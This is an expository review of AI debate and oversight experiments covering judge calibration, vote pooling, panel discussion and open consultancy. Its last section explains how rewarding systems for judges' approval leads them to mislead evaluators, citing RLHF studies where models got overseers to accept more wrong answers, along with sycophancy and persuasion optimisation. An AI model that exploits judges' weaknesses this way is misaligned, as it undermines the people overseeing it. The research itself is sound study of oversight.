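The judges also began with little or no opinion in 91% of the debates in the 2023 experiment, giving a first probability between 45% and 55%. There were almost no first verdicts to correct or overturn, so we cannot calculate correction and misleading rates.

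### Calibration and pooled votes

To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 11 percentage points in human debate and 17 in human consultancy. Judges were overconfident when they reported high confidence. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, only four points more than for all verdicts.

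The judges were overconfident, and a few confident mistakes cancelled out the value of many correct verdicts. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24 under the logarithmic scoring rule, or roughly −1 without the penalty for extra rounds, which is no better than always answering 50%. These judges were right 74% of the time and would have scored −0.83 if they had reported 74% on every verdict.

Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were underconfident in debate, perhaps partly because the scale stopped at 95%. Keeping only the debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Stated confidence separated better verdicts from worse ones, but even the doubtful verdicts were far better than guesses. At every confidence threshold, the retained verdicts were more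 accurate in debate than in consultancy.

Each question had four to eight verdicts under each procedure, so Khan and colleagues could also test ways of pooling them. They compared a simple majority, the single most confident verdict, and two confidence-weighted votes, one that added up the stated confidence behind each answer and one that squared the confidences first. Every method improved accuracy under every procedure, and confidence weighting did best. In debate, it raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

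If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right 98.6% of the time. The pooled verdicts came close to this, so these judges seem to have made mistakes mostly on different questions. With only 47 questions, though, each question changes the result by about two percentage points.

Khan and colleagues do not establish whether pooling verdicts cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. In the interactive debates, each judge's questions led to a different transcript, so a judge who read a weak argument for the correct answer could be outvoted by others who read a stronger one. A panel whose members all read the same transcript would not have this benefit.

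Combining repeated verdicts from one model judge helped less. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo cut its errors in debate by 19%, and adding more votes didn't reduce them further. In consultancy, voting made the model judge very slightly less accurate.

### Judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

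The judges assessed specific claims, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges had only the arguments to judge by. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

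After debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference between the groups came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptics' by 5.

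The published figures are detailed enough to work out the correction and misleading rates.

| | Accuracy before and after | Correction rate | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judges, debate | 63.2%, 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| All judges, consultancy | 61.4%, 60.0% | 46% | 31% |
| Mainstream judges, debate | 64.2%, 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy | 63.4%, 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
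| Sceptics, debate | 62.0%, 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptics, consultancy | 59.3%, 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of judges who started out wrong. Debate did better only because it misled half as many of those who started out right. Given how many judges started out right, arguments raised accuracy only if they corrected judges at more than about 1.6 or 1.7 times the rate at which they misled them. The ratio was 3.0 in debate and 1.5 in consultancy, so only debate raised accuracy.

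Consultants were persuasive even when they were wrong. Judges who were right switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the truth. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but 60% of all judges whose consultant disagreed with them changed their answer.

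In consultancy, judges who were more confident in a correct first verdict were less likely to be misled. Consultancy misled 41% of those whose confidence was below 40 and 27% of those whose confidence was 70 or more. In debate, where the AI faced an opponent, the rates were 12% and 13%, so confidence made little difference. Among judges who began with the wrong answer, the confident ones were harder to correct. Debate corrected 62% of the least confident group and 33% of the most confident, though these groups were small.

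After hearing the arguments, judges in both procedures were overconfident, especially when they reported confidence above 80. Rahman and colleagues summarised this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after consultancy, read as a probability, was less accurate than always saying 50%. Among mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20% after consultancy and 10% after debate.

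Part of debate's advantage may come from its judges, who were more practised and more carefully selected than the consultancy judges. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' first verdicts were only slightly more accurate, but they may have been harder to mislead, so the true effect of debate could be smaller than ten points.

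The experiment was also a weak test of the influence of prior beliefs, because the sceptics' general views did not often seem to lead them to the wrong answer on these claims. Their first verdicts were nearly as accurate as those of mainstream judges. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions on which a mistaken belief points to the false answer.

### Checking a model that is usually right

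Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well people check an AI system that is right more often than they are. People who use AI at work usually face such a system, rather than a consultant that is wrong half the time.

They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. For every question, a judge went through four steps:

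1. The judge gave a probability for each answer.
2. The judge read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was in fact right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.
3. The judge gave a new probability.
4. The judge spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

Half the judges also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. Judges with these suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research.

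The judges could have matched the model's accuracy while sometimes disagreeing with it. For example, they would also have reached 74% if they had rejected 10% of its right answers and 26% of its wrong ones. If a model is right 75% of the time, checking improves accuracy only when judges reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, that ratio must exceed 19. This is the same condition as the one for correction and misleading rates, with the model's answer in place of the judge's first verdict.

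Research made judges more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. By the end, the odds they gave its answer had risen about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Their confidence was therefore some evidence of whether the model was right, but an organiser who approved answers whenever confidence rose would have approved many errors.

Some rises of this kind are reasonable. Suppose a judge gives the model's answer a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 40% of wrong answers but never cast doubt on a right one. A judge who finds no contradiction should then be 83% sure. Research will find no contradiction for 60% of wrong answers, so even a careful judge will often become more confident in an error. But confidence in the other 40% should fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to 50%. In the experiment the average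 went up, which suggests that judges took their failure to find a contradiction as stronger evidence than it was.

The judges' written explanations fit this. One judge who had accepted a wrong answer found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another said they had understood little of the legal research and sided with the model because it was usually right.

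Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment cannot isolate this cause, because no group researched the questions without first seeing the model's answer. Difficult subjects and misleading web pages could also have led judges to the same errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, recommends testing whether extra time helps or hurts judges who start with the wrong belief.

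Judges who had GPT-4's fact-checking suggestions moved toward its wrong answers just as much as judges without them, and moved less toward its right ones. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model got wrong and thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the truth. When a model helps judges check its own answers, its help may therefore have the same blind spots that caused its errors.

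In an earlier experiment with a simple form of debate, Recchia and colleagues let 192 people chat freely with an older model, GPT-3.5, and also showed half of them a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with it and 73% for those who also read both arguments. Both groups did worse than the model, though the arguments may have narrowed the gap. The two sides never answered each other, so the experiment is not evidence about longer debates.

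### Knowing the answer or deferring

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Participants said they cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought these strategies had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person answering four-option questions knows 40% of the answers, recognises which ones they know, and guesses the rest. Alone, this person gets 55% right. If the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, a person who copies it whenever they don't know gets 79%. This is higher than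 either would score alone, even though the person has not evaluated any of the model's arguments.

On the general-knowledge questions, participants tended to do worse in longer conversations. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and did best when they sent none. A second set of transcripts, from sessions with a stronger model, showed the same pattern. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, where few could have already known the answer.

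People probably talked longer about questions they found hard, and they would have got more of those wrong anyway, so the link between long conversations and wrong answers does not show that questioning the model did harm. But the reanalysis still weakens the claim that people succeeded by spotting flaws in the model's reasoning.

Deferring in this way works best when the person has knowledge that the model lacks. In the example, if the model were right 95% of the time, the person would add only two percentage points. The person would add nothing on questions beyond their knowledge, and those are the questions that most need better methods of oversight.

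### How often the consultant is right

The two kinds of consultant test different abilities in judges. When experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, they test whether judges can resist persuasion. Judges who believe everything score 50%, and they can do better only by telling good arguments from bad ones. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its own answer and is usually right, which tests whether judges know when to defer. This baseline is harder to beat because judges who believe everything already do well.

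To see how much this matters, we can take judges' behaviour from the experiments with assigned sides and change only how often the consultant is right. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges ended up accepting 84% of the consultants' right answers and rejecting 37% of the wrong ones. Michael and colleagues' judges rejected 60% of the human consultants' wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones.

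| How often the consultant is right | Accuracy from accepting everything | Accuracy of judges like those of Michael and colleagues | Accuracy of judges like those of Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 82% |

Both groups of judges are more accurate than simple acceptance when the consultant is right half the time, but less accurate when it is right 95% of the time, even though they are equally good at judging arguments in both cases. Real judges would probably trust the consultant more if they knew its record, which would raise their accuracy but also lead them to accept more of its rare errors.

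Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight when the model is usually right. A judge who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will catch no errors. To catch a system that occasionally deceives, organisers need to report separately how many wrong answers judges reject.

Debate has so far succeeded mostly in comparisons with assigned consultants. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any other procedure than with open consultancy using a leading model. They suggest that future experiments use open consultancy as a baseline, and that some show judges the model's own answer before the debate begins. In practice, judges will often know or guess that answer.

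Assigning sides also guarantees that one of the two answers is right, but in real use both may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako examined cases where both AI systems had produced wrong solutions, with a language model as the judge. Its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Human judges might be less prone to this, but we can't find out from experiments that always include a right answer.

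## Experiments with panels of judges

Organisers with several judges for each case can count their separate votes or let them discuss the case first. Carro and colleagues tested both approaches with people who had just read an AI debate, then ran similar tests on panels of language models.

### The people, the questions and the debaters

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses, although the groups in their detailed results add up to 493. Each person judged a single case, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect the next. The cases came from 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Everyone gave a verdict and a confidence before and after reading the arguments, in one of five conditions:

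- a consultancy, then the same question again
- a debate, then the same question again
- a debate, then a different question on the same subject
- a debate, the same question again, then a discussion with other people and a third verdict
- a debate, the same question again, then a discussion with two language models and a third verdict

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued each debate, one for the true statement and one for the false, in three rounds of at most 100 words each. They were instructed to persuade the judge but had not been trained on earlier verdicts to find judges' weaknesses. They also could not choose which falsehood to defend. In the debate about supersonic aviation, one copy had to argue that no reliable supersonic airliner had existed, while the other could cite Concorde. A system trained to win might do better with a false claim of its own choosing, so the results may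 make debate look safer than it would be in training.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. One general belief they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Some of the people they classed as mistaken may therefore have had good reasons for their answers.

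### How many judges the arguments corrected or misled

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% when people only read a debate and answered again. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. People in the two discussion conditions also gave a second verdict before talking to anyone, so their answers provide two more tests of reading a debate without discussing it.

| | People | Accuracy before and after | Wrong judges corrected | Right judges misled |
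|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3%, 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0%, 63.0% | 21 of 61 (34%) | 7 of 66 (11%) |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5%, 54.3% | 18 of 52 (35%) | 14 of 53 (26%) |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5%, 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

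Debate corrected no more of the judges who were initially wrong than consultancy did, but it misled far fewer of those who were initially right. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment on COVID-19 claims, which makes the pattern more credible.

The combined gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect of debate than the debate-only group's gain of sixteen. That group happened to start with unusually low accuracy, which left more wrong judges to correct. The high misleading rate in the last debate group is harder to explain, since these people had read the same kind of debate as the others and had not yet encountered the language models. It may be due to chance or to a difference in who signed up.

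If the combined rates stayed the same for easier questions, debate would stop raising accuracy once about 69% of judges started out right.

Across the three groups, debate raised accuracy more among people with a mistaken general belief (from 28% to 44%) than among people with the true one (from 65% to 70%), but only because more of the first group started out wrong. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 33% of those with the mistaken belief and 38% of those with the true one. Among judges who started out right, it misled 28% of those with the mistaken belief and 12% of those with the true one. A mistaken general belief therefore made people somewhat worse judges of the debate.

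In the condition that ended with a different question, 58.4% of people answered it correctly, compared with 50.6% for their earlier question on the same subject. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions. The margin of error on the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so people may have been guessing.

### What confidence revealed

Consultancy made people more confident than debate did, although it did not make them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. An organiser who compared the procedures by confidence would have chosen consultancy, even though debate worked better.

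Confidence was more useful within debate. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised the share that were right from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. With so few verdicts, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the extra point from the stricter threshold is too small to be meaningful.

The verdicts below 85 were right about 56% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the verdicts that a threshold discarded were right about 77% of the time. A threshold therefore wastes more information when the unsure judges are right more often.

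People who were unsure before the debate gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than people who were confident, depending on the cutoff Carro and colleagues used to separate the two groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

### Voting in groups of three

Carro and colleagues tested voting without bringing any panels together. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. In half of the groups, most members held the true general belief, and in the other half, most held the mistaken one.

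| | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority, all 72 groups | 31 (43.1%) | 45 (62.5%) |
| Confidence-weighted vote, all 72 groups | 33 (45.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |
| Plain majority, 36 groups with mostly true beliefs | 24 (66.7%) | 30 (83.3%) |
| Plain majority, 36 groups with mostly mistaken beliefs | 7 (19.4%) | 15 (41.7%) |

Confidence-weighted voting gave the correct verdict for two more of the 72 groups than a plain majority vote did, both before and after the debate. That difference is too small to show that weighting helped, although Carro and colleagues describe it as the best method for human judges. Under both rules, accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher after the debate than before it.

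Their weighting also gave confident judges little extra influence. They weighted each judge's vote by stated confidence, so one judge could overrule the other two only if their confidence exceeded the other two's combined. A judge who was 95% confident would lose to two who were 50% confident. With log-odds weights, the same judge would overrule two who were 75% confident, so those weights would have changed more verdicts, which could have made the panel more or less accurate.

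Confidence might help as a threshold but do little as a weight for another reason. A threshold can raise accuracy by keeping the easy cases, where judges are both confident and right. Weighting can help only if, among people judging the same case, the more confident ones are more often right. The selective accuracy figures do not separate these two effects, so an organiser cannot use them to decide whether to give the most confident member of a panel more say.

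The large gain under both rules comes mostly from debate making individuals more accurate. Among the 216 people in the groups, debate corrected 43 and misled 15, which raised individual accuracy by 13 points. When judges are right about half the time and err independently, taking the majority verdict of three multiplies any change in their accuracy by about 1.5. A 13-point individual gain then becomes a 19.5-point group gain, almost exactly what the groups showed.

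After the debate, 62.5% of groups were right, compared with 58.6% of all debate readers. By this comparison, voting itself added about four percentage points. Voting also could not correct groups whose members shared a mistaken belief. Debate doubled their accuracy, but most of them still chose the false statement.

### Discussion after the debate

In the discussion condition, two to four people met in an online chat after reading the debate and giving their second verdicts. A coordinator posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Nobody had to agree, and each person then gave a third verdict.

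Discussion changed few verdicts. Of the 127 people, 80 were right before it and 79 were right after. Six moved to the right answer, seven moved away from it, and the other 114 kept their verdict. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so people became surer without being right more often, as they did with consultancy.

The people who talked with language models did slightly better, from 57 right out of 105 to 60, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Carro and colleagues had assigned the two models opposite statements to defend, so the conversation was more like a second short debate than a talk with fellow judges. Confidence again rose by five points.

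These results suggest that the discussions were not worth the time, but they do not show that voting is more accurate than discussion, because the 62.5% for voting is a share of groups and the 62.2% after discussion is a share of individuals. If people who are each right 62% of the time voted in threes and made independent errors, about 68% of their majorities would be right. A fair test would let half of the panels talk and then count every panel's votes the same way.

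### Panels of language models

Carro and colleagues had more control over a panel's make-up when the judges were language models. They wrote a true or false general belief into each model's instructions, then built panels in which one side had a majority of one, such as two to one or four to three. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For others, they mixed five models from three companies and gave each judge an invented identity, with details such as a religion and a political affiliation.

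| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, told to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: the fall when three copies had to agree and the rise in mixed panels of seven. The figures for panels told to agree are based on group decisions, and the other figures are based on individual verdicts.

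Part of the drop in accuracy under forced agreement may come from the scoring. Carro and colleagues counted panels that never agreed as wrong, and there were about 16 of these among the 386 panels, compared with a net loss of 19. But the pressure to agree clearly changed how the models behaved. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority switched sides 25% of the time when free to disagree and 54% of the time when told to agree. Judges in the majority switched 8% of the time when free to disagree and 5% when told to agree.

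In free discussion among three copies, minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, and those with the false belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that being right helped minority judges keep their answers. It did help in mixed panels of seven, where 11% of minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer and 28% of those with the false belief adopted it.

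The mixed panels differed from the others in several ways, so their results don't establish that variety makes discussion work. Their members had different identities as well as different underlying models, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Models in mixed panels were also less likely to follow a false belief in their instructions, and these panels were about ten points more accurate before they read any debate. They may have done better because more of their members knew the answer and could explain it, whereas copies of one model with the same knowledge have less to tell each other.

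The votes of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 show what confidence weighting can gain and lose.

| Panels of seven copies, after the debate | Plain majority right | Confidence-weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven had the true belief | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| Four of seven had the false belief | 20.7% | 42.9% |
| All panels | 56.3% | 62.1% |

Weighting let confident minorities win more often. This helped by 22 points when the minority's belief was true and hurt by about 11 points when it was false. The overall gain depends on the experiment's design, in which half of the panels had a misinformed majority. Weighting would have made the results worse if more than about two thirds of the panels had had a well-informed majority.

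Confidence was also misleading for individual models. Among judges given a false belief in their instructions, right answers usually came with lower confidence than wrong ones, because the models gave higher confidence to answers that fitted the belief. Koriat found something similar in people, who tended to be confident in the common answer whether or not it was true.

Discussion also failed in a simpler task. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small language models judge whether another model's answers to test questions were right, and gave them the correct answers for comparison. When three models criticised each other's verdicts over up to five rounds, accuracy fell in every configuration tested. Majority voting among the strongest models helped by only 0.06 points, since they were already right nearly 90% of the time.

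### Why groups of people become surer without becoming more accurate

Research on human groups helps to explain why discussion so often raises confidence without improving accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve but could not talk. Each gave five estimates per question, and between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

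Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. They also became more confident than students who saw nothing. The following identity shows how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, which average 110. If both move to 110 after exchanging guesses, each is closer to the truth, but the average is still 110. The organiser has also lost a useful warning, because the two people now agree on a wrong number instead of giving guesses that are far apart with the truth between them.

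*The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) showed that yes-or-no questions carry a greater risk. People who exchange numerical estimates can settle on the average, but a yes-or-no vote has no middle option. Someone who learns that most others agree with them has little reason to switch, so most switching comes from the minority and the majority grows.

Becker and colleagues had 60 groups of 20 people vote, see how the others had voted, and then vote again. Where the majority was right at first, the share of right votes rose by 9.3 percentage points on average, and no group got worse. Where the majority was wrong, the share fell by 6.3 points, with 17 groups getting worse and four getting better. In one group, a 53% majority for the wrong answer grew to 74%, so anyone who saw only the second vote would have thought the group was fairly sure.

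People who were wrong changed their votes more often than people who were right (21% vs. 13%). So individuals were responding to something besides the majority, perhaps their own doubts, but this was not enough to correct wrong majorities.

A group's vote can get worse even while its average estimate improves. Becker and colleagues give an example from an earlier experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After people saw each other's estimates, the average rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth, but the share of estimates below 600 also rose, from 74% to 84%. If the group had been voting on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories, its support for the wrong answer would have grown.

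Some people also conform without changing their minds. *Making better decisions in groups* describes Solomon Asch's experiment, in which a participant had to match lines by length after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 40% of the time, even though they could see the right answer. A private ballot removes the need to fit in, but a judge may still follow the majority because they believe the others know better.

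### When talking helps

Discussion can also improve accuracy. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four questions. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first estimates.

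A second try alone does not explain this improvement, since people's revised estimates on questions that the groups had not discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The groups also did more than average their members' answers or follow the most confident person, because their answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules that Navajas and colleagues simulated. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most.

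Keeping the groups separate was important. Discussion made people in the same group more alike, but it made the groups differ more from one another, so averaging across groups still cancelled many errors. The average of the group answers was more accurate than the average of the members' separate estimates only when there were at least three groups of five. When Navajas and colleagues averaged people's revised answers, taking each person from a different group gave 26% less error than taking whole groups. An organiser with fifteen judges would therefore do better to form three separate groups than to put everyone in one room.

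Several differences may explain why discussion helped these groups and not those of Carro and colleagues. People guessing the height of a tower can each contribute something different, such as the number of floors in a building they know, whereas people who have all read the same short debate have less to add. A group can also compromise on a number, but not on a choice between two statements. Finally, Navajas and colleagues gained most by combining several groups, while Carro and colleagues looked only at whether individuals improved.

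*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that whether social influence helps or harms a group depends on how accurate and how varied its opinions are at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how spread out the first estimates are and how far a few people dominate the exchange. Organisers of AI oversight can measure how varied their judges' first verdicts are, but on real cases they cannot see how accurate those verdicts are, so they cannot know in advance whether a discussion will strengthen a right majority or a wrong one.

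For this reason, Becker and colleagues recommend that people vote independently when a group has to decide by voting. If people must talk, they suggest sharing facts but not opinions about the answer. In the debate about where to go on holiday, a judge could usefully tell the others that an expedited passport takes two weeks, but reporting only a vote for Alaska would give them a reason to conform.

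## Experiments with AI systems rewarded for convincing people

Carro and colleagues' experiment used debaters that had not been trained on judges' earlier verdicts. When a system is rewarded for convincing judges, its arguments adapt to them, and an error rate measured beforehand may no longer apply.

### What a reward for approval favours

Suppose judges accept or reject each answer a system gives, and the system's reward is the share they accept. Let q be the share of its answers that are right, t the share of right answers that judges accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

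approval = qt + (1 − q)f.

Suppose a system gives the right answer 50% of the time (q), and judges approve 80% of its right answers (t) and 40% of its wrong ones (f). Judges then approve 60% of all its answers. Approval rises to 70% if the system improves until it is right 75% of the time, or if it gets no better at the task but judges come to approve 60% of its wrong answers. Since both changes earn the same reward, training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn.

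Misleading the judges also weakens the system's incentive to be right. On average, a right answer earns t − f more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 0.4 at the start of this example and falls to 0.2 once judges accept 60% of wrong answers. The benefit of raising f is proportional to 1 − q, so it is largest on questions the system usually gets wrong.

The misleading rate can rise even if the judges stay the same. Suppose a system uses ten kinds of argument for false answers equally often. Nine of them each mislead 10% of judges, and the tenth misleads 60%. An organiser who tests the judges will measure a misleading rate of 15%. If training then leads the system to use only the tenth kind, the rate rises to 60%.

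*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an answer is correct, and the human reward on whether a person with limited time approves it. The training reward is an automatic approximation of the human reward, such as a reward model. A system can exploit the training reward with answers that people will notice and reject, such as gibberish that happens to score well. The danger is greater when the training reward reproduces people's own weaknesses, because answers that exploit it will also win over human judges. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one such weakness, a bias in people's preferences that makes the reward favour uncritical agreement.

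### The 2024 experiment on training with human feedback

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with two small language models. One answered two-option questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote simple tests.

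They then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after training. The 35 evaluators of the story questions could consult the story but had three minutes per question. The ten evaluators of the programs were students with programming experience. They had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Story questions, specialised reward model | Story questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
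| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the rise. After training with the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They were also more often fully confident when they accepted a wrong answer about a story. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they were not trying less hard.

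Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the model was given only the opening of each story during training, about a tenth of an average story. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the formula above, q could hardly rise, so persuasion was almost the only way to increase approval.

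Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

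The repair covered one of the three cases, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we do not know whether people would accept fewer of the repaired system's wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' measurements of their evaluators remain valid, but they come from a system that could rarely have learned the right answer and was trained with a reward that could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Developers can avoid this by supplying the relevant information when they have it, but they cannot easily avoid it on tasks where no available judge can recognise a right answer. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say that training on user feedback has already caused this in deployed products.

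*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar side effect of training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a test about products for sale, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to create a false impression.

### Choosing replies by how far they move people

Experiments on political persuasion are much larger, and some optimise AI systems directly for changing people's minds. Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so these experiments cannot show whether people were corrected or misled. They can show how much more persuasive optimisation makes the systems and how it affects the accuracy of individual claims.

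In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. For one part of the work, they used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Khan and colleagues had selected arguments in much the same way, but they used a model's judgment instead of records of people changing their minds.

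With openly available models, this selection moved opinion a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. One small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. The gain was only 0.6 points for models their developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice. Training the openly available models to imitate successful conversations made their claims more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

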